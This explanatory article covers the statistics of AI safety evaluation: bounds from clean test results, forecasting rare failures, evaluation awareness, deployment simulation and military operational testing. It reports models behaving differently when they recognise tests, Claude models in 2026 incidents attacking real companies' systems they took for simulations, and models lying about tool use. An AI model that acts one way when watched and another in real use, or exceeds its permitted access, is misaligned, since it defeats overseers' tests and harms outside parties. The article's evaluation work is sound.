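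Fixed lists of prompts have a milder form of this problem, because their authors often write many versions of the same request. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each group of similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between their results. Suppose 520 prompts consist of 20 requests, each worded 26 ways. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.5, so the list gives about as much information as 149 independent prompts, and the upper limit rises from 0.6 to about 2 percent. If every version of a request always gave the same result, there would effectively be only 20 independent trials, and the limit would be 14 percent.

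Evaluators also have to distinguish prompts from responses, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Kaur's example is the published report on Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The company tested 328 prompts and found a harmful response to four, or 1.2 percent. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. That missing figure matters more for predicting harm in use, because users receive responses.

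### Benchmark prompts and ordinary chats

A clean result also applies only to the kind of input in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Kaur used two similarity measures, one that compared the words in the prompts and one that used a neural network to compare their meaning. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second, but only about 0.055 to the user queries on both.

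The benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, and their designers did not intend them to. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because people chat about everything from cooking to computer code, while the benchmarks contain only harmful requests. Kaur also warns that the comparison does not show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks, since they could differ from ordinary chats and still closely resemble attackers' messages. Finding out would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur believes none exists and considers building one a higher priority than making benchmarks longer.

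Without such a link between test and use, a clean result sets no limit on failures in the field. A model might refuse all 520 requests in English and comply with the same requests in another language.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened

Developers can get more from a test of limited size by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, begin with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Their method has five steps:

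1. Collect a set of queries, such as 1,000, from the population that the model will face.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, for example by sampling many responses to it.
3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to estimate the highest score among a much larger number of queries.

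The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large or small values. The maximum of many independent draws tends to follow one of three kinds of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the relationship in step 4 is nearly a straight line at the highest scores. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores behave this way.

To illustrate the extrapolation with invented numbers, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by another third each time the number of queries rises tenfold. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of about 10^−2.67, or 0.2 percent, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^−1.78, or 1.7 percent. A developer who sampled one response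 to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures.

Small probabilities can also add up even when no single query is especially dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63 percent.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents. They used a small set of queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set, then compared the forecast with the true value. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

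Across all the sample sizes tested, 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, and 34 percent were too low. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten. The forecasts are still useful for deciding whether a risk deserves attention, but they are a weak basis for promising that a failure will stay below a fixed rate.

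In most of these tests, the researchers defined failure as one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because they could calculate its probability without sampling thousands of responses. They also ran a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 responses to each query. In 75 percent of cases in that test, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

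The models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, date from 2024, and the results may not carry over to current ones. The larger query sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones, whereas a developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion has to extrapolate by a factor of one million.

### Later tests of the forecasts

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (May 2026) used the method on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For one small model, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low, though they chose that case to illustrate a large error.

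They trace such errors to two assumptions. The first is that the line stays straight, but it may curve beyond the queries the evaluator has seen. The second is that the test set includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. Suppose role-play in one particular language makes up one query in 5,000 and is unusually dangerous. A set of 1,000 queries will probably contain no examples, so the line will describe only the safer queries. No forecaster can correct for this if the model's behaviour on common queries reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones.

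Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. This training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and typically about threefold for the small model on toxic prompts. Developers still need a large training set that contains the rare kinds of query, so the technique will not reveal a danger that nobody has thought to include.

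Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had more success with extreme value theory. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, they found that they could accurately predict average and worst-case harm on queries they had not tested. They also used small open models, so the results probably differ more because of the queries and behaviours than the models. A developer can check which result applies by forecasting from 1,000 old queries and comparing the forecast with the results on 100,000 others from the same source.

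Angell and colleagues' main contribution is a way to estimate elicitation probabilities with less compute. They first sent 313 harmful requests to five models 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it produced its most likely response, but to 74 percent of them at least once in 10,000 samples. The automated judge may have mislabeled some of these answers. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for about 63 percent of the requests that the model always answered safely.

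The researchers altered a model's internal activations to make it less safe, then sampled from the altered version. They weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, compared with the altered one. For example, if the altered model gives an answer 10 percent of the time and the original gives it 0.01 percent of the time, the answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's internals, so an outside evaluator could not use it on most commercial models. The researchers also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could alter a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

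*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the rate of rare failures using only a model's answers. The method finds the prompts that come closest to causing a failure, generates similar ones, and repeats. If each round keeps the 10 percent of prompts closest to failure, three rounds lead to behaviour that one original prompt in 1,000 would cause. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers.

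But their prompts are strings of randomly selected text fragments. Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how common the behaviour will be in use. Tests built from real user traffic would better reflect actual use, but they are less precise when failures are very rare. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score estimates of even smaller probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where ordinary sampling is impractical.

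### Assumptions that an opponent breaks

Both the rule of three and the forecasts assume that test and field inputs come from the same fixed distribution. An opponent can break this assumption by making a rare input common. Suppose one ordinary request in 10 million causes a failure, and a test on a million requests finds none, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at three in a million. Some users then discover a wording that causes the failure every time, and their messages grow to one request in 10,000. The failure rate is now about one in 10,000, more than 30 times the limit, although the model has not changed and the evaluator calculated the limit correctly.

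The failures also stop being independent. A service might go for months without one and then have thousands in a day after someone posts a working jailbreak online. An average failure rate would give its operators little idea of how many harmful answers they might have to handle at once.

The forecast can also fail when an attacker adapts. Jones and colleagues estimate how dangerous the best of 100,000 separately written queries will be, but someone who learns from each answer might write an equally dangerous one after a few hundred attempts. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only attackers who do not adapt, and that they did not test what happens when the kinds of query change.

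Evaluators can make the statistics partly valid again by counting each whole attack campaign as one trial. If 300 independent campaigns all fail, the rule of three puts the chance that another campaign of the same kind succeeds below about 1 percent. At eight hours each, 300 campaigns would take 2,400 hours of expert work, more than one person does in a year. Attack software could run them with far less expert time, but the 1 percent limit would then apply only to attacks by that software, not to attacks by people who try something else.

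## Models that recognise tests, and tests built from real use

A clean result is weak evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. A model shows evaluation awareness when it identifies its situation as a test, whether or not it is one.

Suppose a model misbehaves at rate m_test in situations it takes for tests and at rate m_real in situations it takes for real use. Let a be the share of test cases that it takes for tests, and e the share of field cases that it takes for tests. If the cases are otherwise alike:

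test rate = a × m_test + (1 − a) × m_real

field rate = e × m_test + (1 − e) × m_real

field rate − test rate = (a − e) × (m_real − m_test)

A model might identify 99 percent of test cases and 5 percent of field cases as tests. If it misbehaves once per 1,000 cases it believes are tests and five times per 1,000 cases it believes are real, its misbehaviour rate is 1.04 per 1,000 in the test and 4.8 per 1,000 in the field. If it behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, the gap is zero, however good it is at recognising tests. If it behaves worse when it suspects a test, the test overstates the risk.

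### Measuring recognition

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. From a list of 20 questions, they chose up to five for each model that best revealed its ability to tell the two apart. One question asks whether the purpose is to get a useful output or to evaluate the model. A transcript's score is the share of questions to which the model answers "test".

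The AUC of these scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Li and colleagues preferred AUC to a simple count because a question that mentions testing may raise a model's scores for all transcripts. If the scores rise equally, the ranking of the transcripts stays the same, and so does the AUC, but they acknowledge that the rise may not be equal.

The writing style of the transcripts also affects the scores. In a separate comparison, all six models rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote the replies explained 11 percent of the variation in scores, though it should have explained none. An evaluator who takes real conversations from one company's model and tests from another's may therefore be measuring style.

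Li and colleagues treat the results of direct questioning as an upper limit on awareness, since a model that cannot identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. They assume the model answers honestly, but did not check this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds that asking a model afterwards does not reveal whether it recognised the test while it was answering.

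Researchers also count the remarks about tests in a model's written reasoning. The count depends on the grading rules. *Value Leakage* (2026), for example, includes hedged remarks such as "this might be a test". The count misses anything the model does not write down.

A third method is to look for the distinction in a model's internal activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the activations contained the information, but not that the models used it.

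### Cues that reveal a test

In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts as tests or real conversations. It labelled as tests 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests and 5.4 percent of the real conversations. Its reasoning mostly referred to obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people doing school assignments or informally trying out the model.

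*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* attributes models' awareness of being tested in a set of workplace scenarios to the plausibility of the task rather than the realism of the scenario. If so, convincing emails and company names would do little to disguise a test when no employer would give an AI that job.

Evaluators sometimes start a test partway through a conversation by inserting replies that the model never wrote. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models can distinguish such text from their own with better-than-chance accuracy, sometimes by its style or formatting. A test built from a real conversation can therefore look artificial to the model.

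### Recognition and changed behaviour

To show that a model's awareness of being tested distorts the results, researchers have to change that awareness and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. That suggests its ordinary test results were too favourable, although suppressing a feature may also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to tests.

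The effect does not always go in that direction. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, some models comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem absent. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of ability than when it described a test of safety. A count that combines both kinds of reasoning could stay the same while compliance changed a great deal.

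Researchers can check their methods on a model whose behaviour they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* trained a model to add type hints, which are harmless labels in computer code, during tests but not in use. Adjusting the model's activations during a test made it write code as it would in use. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied a similar model and removed every detected mention of tests from its reasoning. It still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller model kept a gap of 65 points. A transcript with no mention of a test therefore doesn't prove that the model behaved as it would in use.

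*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a model's ability to recognise a test varies independently of its ability to act on that recognition. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests. This was reasonable because the evaluator could not show that the results were right, even though recognition alone does not prove them wrong.

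### Real systems mistaken for part of a test

In 2026 several Claude models made the opposite error and treated real systems as part of an exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in July, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September. In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to retrieve a secret from a fictional target, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

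| Model | Its description of the outside systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Broke into an outside system, then stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Downloaded and changed a company's user records |
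| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise, but not simulated | Gained control of an outside machine and read one person's information |

In July Anthropic explained the attacks by saying the models had apparently believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. Only two of the four models had described the internet as simulated, and one of those had overlooked a lot of evidence. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident by itself, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only 1 percent of its actions. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model had to raise the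 question itself. It often did, describing the evidence as simulated in 72 percent of its actions.

Anthropic then replayed the incident with edited evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real network made it more likely to say the target might be real (about 88 percent of replays, up from 11 percent), but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time either way. When it was told explicitly that the host was live on the public internet, it did not use the original route in any replay.

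Opus 4.7 responded to a different cue: whether it had permission. It attacked or browsed the real company's site in about 69 percent of unedited replays, and in about 67 percent when researchers added a record showing that the business was real. A notice that access was forbidden cut this to 23 percent, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A test that varied only the realism of the target would not have revealed this.

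Anthropic built a test that gave models a task with no permitted solution, in a setting with some signs of being simulated and some of being real. Its earlier tests had never combined these features. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent and Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent. In every harmful run, the model correctly described the situation as at least partly fake. Anthropic warns that the rates are probably inflated because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

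Even if a model behaves well whenever it considers a situation real, a developer can safely dismiss such results only if e, the share of field cases that the model mistakes for tests, is close to zero. Suppose a model does something harmful in 30 percent of the impossible tasks it considers simulated and in none that it considers real. If it mistakes 2 percent of real impossible tasks for simulations, it will do harm in 0.6 percent of all real impossible tasks.

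The four incidents do not show how often this happens. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, but in most of them the model had not been told to attack anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also distinguishes these cases from one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported, in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

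### Deployment simulation step by step

One way to make a test less recognisable is to build it from real use. Deployment simulation runs a candidate model on contexts taken from past conversations to predict how it will behave after release. Physical simulators imitate the surroundings of an aircraft or vehicle, but here most of the surroundings are text that the developer already has. Williams and colleagues proceed as follows:

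1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
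5. After release, apply the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Step 5 uses the same grader, so the study measures how well the forecasts predict the grader's labels. If the grader misses half the deceptive replies both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, after automatically removing identifying information. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use.

 

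The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. On April 20, after the release but before looking at the results, they replaced these with final forecasts from an improved simulation.

### Forecasts and results

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, 13 comparable rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92 percent), and the difficult prompts correctly predicted seven (54 percent).

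Three of the six changes that the difficult prompts failed to predict were ties. These concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any prompt, so the test could not predict a change. Without those three cases, the simulation predicted nine of ten changes correctly and the difficult prompts predicted seven. Over all 27 comparable changes, including small ones, the simulation predicted 20 correctly and the difficult prompts 16.

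The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, with the largest errors around ten times that size. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
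| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast of this behaviour's rate was 21 times too low, and it predicted a fall when the rate more than tripled. Yet the simulation's audit would have found the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. A method can succeed at finding a behaviour but fail at estimating its frequency, or the reverse.

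Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was closer on 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score measures how improbable a forecast makes the observed counts, so common behaviours affect it most. The simulation would have scored better than the assumption without the categories for fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and most of its gains came from the one for lying about tools.

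The simulation was the better method for eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the other nine. Developers care most about large changes, but they cannot use this result to choose a method for each category, because they don't learn which rates changed until after release.

The forecasts also exclude business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, software that connects directly to the model, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. People may behave differently in a temporary chat, and a company's software may send requests that no individual would write.

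### Where the errors came from

After release, the researchers could have GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. This gave them three rates for each behaviour:

A = GPT-5.4's simulated rate on conversations from GPT-5.2 (the forecast)

B = GPT-5.4's simulated rate on conversations from GPT-5.4

C = GPT-5.4's actual rate

A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

A/B measures the effect of using older conversations, and B/C measures the difference between the simulation and the real service. The two errors can partly cancel. If A is 10, B is 20 and C is 15, the older conversations halve the estimate and the simulation inflates it by a third, so the forecast, A, is only a third too low.

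The largest errors came mainly from B/C. With a perfect imitation of the service, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real service, and say they have since fixed it. Only forecasts for a later release can show how much the fix helped.

Tools are harder to reproduce because an AI agent may read files, search the web or change a database, and the original files and pages may no longer exist. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore took about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and had another language model invent the tools' responses. They gave that model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

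To check the simulator's realism, researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had no extra help and 49.5 percent when it had all the extra help, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. A stronger model might still find differences.

GPT-5.2 also labelled simulated and real conversations as tests at similar rates, 5.1 percent and 5.4 percent. But in that comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations that an older model began, and the change of style could help it recognise the test. Li and colleagues found that different models' conversations still differed after the last nine messages were regenerated.

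### A test with public conversations

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat, up from 1.75-fold with recent private data. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

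Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for categories such as deception was 3.1-fold instead of 2.5-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. An outside evaluator could use this method to spot a tenfold increase in a behaviour, but not to confirm that its rate had fallen by 20 percent. WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models, so it may be less representative of another company's users or of agents that use tools.

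### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, a developer sends copies of live requests to the new model while the old one continues to answer users. The developer can grade the new model's replies, but users never see them. The requests are current, which removes the error that comes from using old conversations, and the new model can run on the same equipment as the real service. However, it still cannot safely send emails or change files, and the developer does not learn how users would have reacted to its replies, such as how they would have answered a follow-up question.

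In a staged release, the developer gives the new model to a small group first and expands the group if the results are good. This is the only one of the three methods that records how people respond to the new model. If the developer assigns users to the new or old model at random, it can compare the two over the same days, so a holiday or news event affects both groups.

Suppose a behaviour occurs 20 times per 100,000 replies with the old model and 40 times with the new one. With 100,000 independent replies from each, the expected difference of 20 cases is about 2.6 times its standard deviation, so the developer would probably notice it. By then, the new model would have given about 40 users a bad reply. For severe harms, even a small first stage may be too dangerous.

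A model's first users may also be unrepresentative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a period of restricted internal use before wider access within the company. It also describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI's staff are useful first users because they can report faults quickly, but they give a model different work than the public does and have little reason to attack it.

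### Opponents who adapt after release

None of the three methods can measure attacks that people develop after the full release. Past conversations contain attacks on the old model. During shadow running, attackers see only the old model's answers, so they can't learn the new one's weaknesses. A staged release gives a few attackers access to the new model, but perhaps only for days, and someone who finds a weakness may wait for the full release before using it.

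If someone later finds a working attack and others copy it, harmful replies can become much more common than forecast, even if ordinary users behave as predicted.

OpenAI's check on its GPT-5.4 forecasts covered 7 to 21 days after release, so it could not detect slower changes. Misuse can develop over much longer periods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and how malicious use had changed since its 2025 reports.

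An evaluator can estimate the two parts of the risk separately, using deployment simulation for ordinary users and adaptive red teaming for attackers:

expected rate of harmful replies = (1 − α) × ordinary rate + α × attack success rate

Here α is the share of messages that are attacks. The evaluator should calculate the result for several values of α and several levels of attacker effort, because a successful attack tends to attract more attackers.

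## Military operational testing before fielding

A chatbot company can test a new model by replaying past conversations, but an army usually has no past use of a new weapon to replay, so it has to stage that use in an operational test. US law defines this as a field test, under realistic conditions, of whether a weapon is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users". The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), from a panel that advises the defence secretary, contrasts this with developmental testing, which compares a system with its written requirements. A drone can meet every requirement and still be useless if, for example, soldiers can't read its screen in sunlight and no requirement covered that.

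### One drone from requirement to field trial

A hypothetical scout drone uses software to find enemy vehicles in its camera images. A two-person crew checks each detection and sends the vehicle's position to an artillery unit.

Testers need to know how a system will be used. For a drone, that includes who will fly it, where, in what weather and against whom. The Department of Defense calls this the concept of employment. In its February 2025 guidebook, the department asks for testers to join while developers are still working out this concept, since later changes are expensive. It also concedes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are hard to predict, can change with a small change in the input, and depend on the training data in complex ways.

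The guidebook also calls for testable requirements. "Recognises vehicles reliably" is too vague to test, but testers could check "finds at least 85 percent of trucks at 1,500 metres in daylight" with a practical number of flights. A requirement of 99.9 percent would be testable in principle, but by the rule of three, demonstrating it would take about 3,000 flights without a failure.

The guidebook also recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which prove mathematically that software has a certain property. Engineers might prove that a separate control program will never let the drone leave its assigned area, whatever the recogniser outputs, but they could not prove that the recogniser identifies trucks correctly, because nobody can write down exactly which images show trucks.

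The developers train the recogniser, and testers score it on images the developers have never seen. Then they install it in the drone and test it again. Under the Department of Defense's manual for operational testing of AI, testers consider whether shrinking a model to fit the hardware changes its behaviour. They must also allow for the possibility that training twice on the same data can produce different models.

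The operational test should count missions rather than images. A suitable measure for this drone is the share of enemy vehicles in the search area that the crew reports within ten minutes, with a location accurate to within 50 metres. A missed vehicle counts against the drone whether the recogniser overlooked it, the radio link failed or the crew ignored the alert. Ordinary soldiers fly the drone after the normal training course, without the company's engineers beside them. Having developers beside the users, as in DASH-2, helps improve the software but makes it harder to predict how soldiers would manage alone.

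The manual also requires testers to evaluate whether the crew can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it was designed for, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. For example, testers could move the scout drone over terrain it handles badly and record how long the crew keeps trusting its reports.

### A simulated enemy and real jamming

In an operational test, another unit plays the enemy. If its orders specify where to park each truck and which net to use, the test resembles a static attack. In a better test, evaluators give the unit some trucks, nets, decoys and jammers, tell it to stay hidden, and let it change its methods after each flight.

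The manual requires tests of whether a system can survive attack to include four techniques aimed at the AI itself: data poisoning (corrupting the examples it learns from), interrogation (querying it to learn how it works), evasion (disguising inputs) and extraction (getting information out of it). A unit playing the enemy with camouflage nets can test only evasion. The other three need specialists with computers, and perhaps a captured drone to study.

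The enemy simulated in an operational test also needs to have current capabilities. The Defense Science Board found that designers often set a program's requirements years before its final operational test, while the enemy's capabilities keep changing. A drone may therefore meet its contract specifications and pass its developmental tests, but fail the operational one. The board recommended continuously assessing adversaries so that designers learn about new threats, such as a new jammer, before the final test.

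Jamming is hard to stage because a jammer strong enough to stop a drone can also disrupt airliners, phones and emergency radios well beyond the test range. Testers therefore need remote land and permission to transmit. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, has looked for test ranges where the jamming resembles that in Ukraine. In January 2026, the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* put the unit, the Pentagon's AI office and the office responsible for test ranges under one chief technology officer. This might make it easier to match companies with the ranges they need, but it does not add any ranges.

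Even an accurate reproduction of the jamming in Ukraine goes out of date, because both sides keep changing frequencies and equipment. A test range that can switch jamming methods between flights is therefore more useful than one that very accurately reproduces the jamming from a single month at the front.

Simulators can fill some of the gaps. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, possibly including shared models of the enemy. Programs would not each have to build their own tools, and their results would be easier to compare. But a mistake in a shared model, such as an error about an enemy radar, would affect every system tested with it, so some independent models would still be worth paying for.

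### Thirty-six combinations of conditions

Suppose the army expects to fly the scout drone in four terrains, three kinds of weather and three levels of jamming. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, or cells. Ten flights in each cell would total 360 flights, which would take 120 days at three flights a day, plus the time spent waiting for fog.

Combinatorial testing, one of the methods in the Pentagon's manual, can reduce the number of cells. Many faults depend on only one or two conditions, so testers can choose a set of cells that together include every pair of conditions at least once. Twelve cells are enough here. The table shows the jamming level for each combination of terrain and weather.

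| Terrain | Clear | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | None | Moderate | Heavy |
| Forest | Moderate | Heavy | None |
| Town | Heavy | None | Moderate |
| Hills | None | Moderate | Heavy |

The test covers 12 of the 36 combinations of terrain, weather and jamming level, chosen so that each terrain occurs with each kind of weather and each jamming level, and each kind of weather occurs with each jamming level. At ten flights per combination, this takes 120 flights instead of 360. However, the test would miss a fault that appears only in one of the 24 combinations left out, such as a town in fog under heavy jamming.

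To predict results in the other 24 cells, testers need a statistical model. A simple one is:

success rate = base rate × terrain factor × weather factor × jamming factor

Suppose the drone succeeds on 90 percent of flights over open ground in clear weather without jamming. The factors are 0.8 for forest, 0.7 for a town, 0.9 for hills, 0.9 for rain, 0.6 for fog, 0.9 for moderate jamming and 0.7 for heavy jamming. The model then predicts this for a forest in fog under heavy jamming, where nobody has flown:

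0.90 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.30

The model has eight numbers to estimate (a base rate and seven factors) instead of 36 separate success rates. It also makes better use of each flight, because all 40 flights under heavy jamming help estimate the heavy-jamming factor. A success rate of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points with ten flights and 14 with 40.

The model is accurate only if heavy jamming reduces success by the same proportion in fog as in clear weather. This could easily be wrong, because a drone that loses its satellite signal may navigate by camera, and fog would block the camera too. The plan includes two cells that combine fog with heavy jamming, one over open ground and one over hills. If the other ten cells gave the factors above, the model would predict about seven successes in the 20 flights in these two cells. Suppose the drone succeeds in only two.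 If the model were correct, a result that bad would occur by chance only about once in 100 tests, so the testers should add a separate factor for fog combined with heavy jamming.

The evaluators could not add a term for every pair of conditions, because the model would have 24 numbers to estimate from 12 cells. The smaller test can reveal a bad pair but cannot measure the effect of every pair separately.

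Testing fewer cells makes sense when each new combination is expensive, for example because the team has to move to another range. If changing conditions is inexpensive, three flights in each of the 36 cells would cover every combination in only 108 flights. But three flights give little information about any one cell. The model predicts 26 percent success in a town, in fog and under heavy jamming, so a drone with no fault specific to those conditions would fail all three flights about 40 percent of the time.

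A forecast also depends on how common each of the 36 cells will be in the war. If all are equally common, the simple model predicts an average success rate of 55 percent. If the enemy jams heavily on every mission, the prediction falls to 45 percent. Since the enemy chooses the jamming, commanders would learn more from a separate rate for each jamming level than from an overall average.

### Retesting after updates

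The Air Force traditionally tested weapons in separate developmental and operational phases. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), which the Air Force requested, found no clear line between these phases for AI, because developers keep changing the software and some systems keep learning after release. Its main case was Project Maven, the origin of the US targeting platform, which showed that developers have to retrain models when field conditions change unexpectedly.

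Each retrained model is partly untested. Repeating the whole trial is expensive and may not show whether retraining made the model worse. If an update lowered the scout drone's success rate from 52 to 42 percent, repeating all 120 flights would show a statistically significant drop less than half the time.

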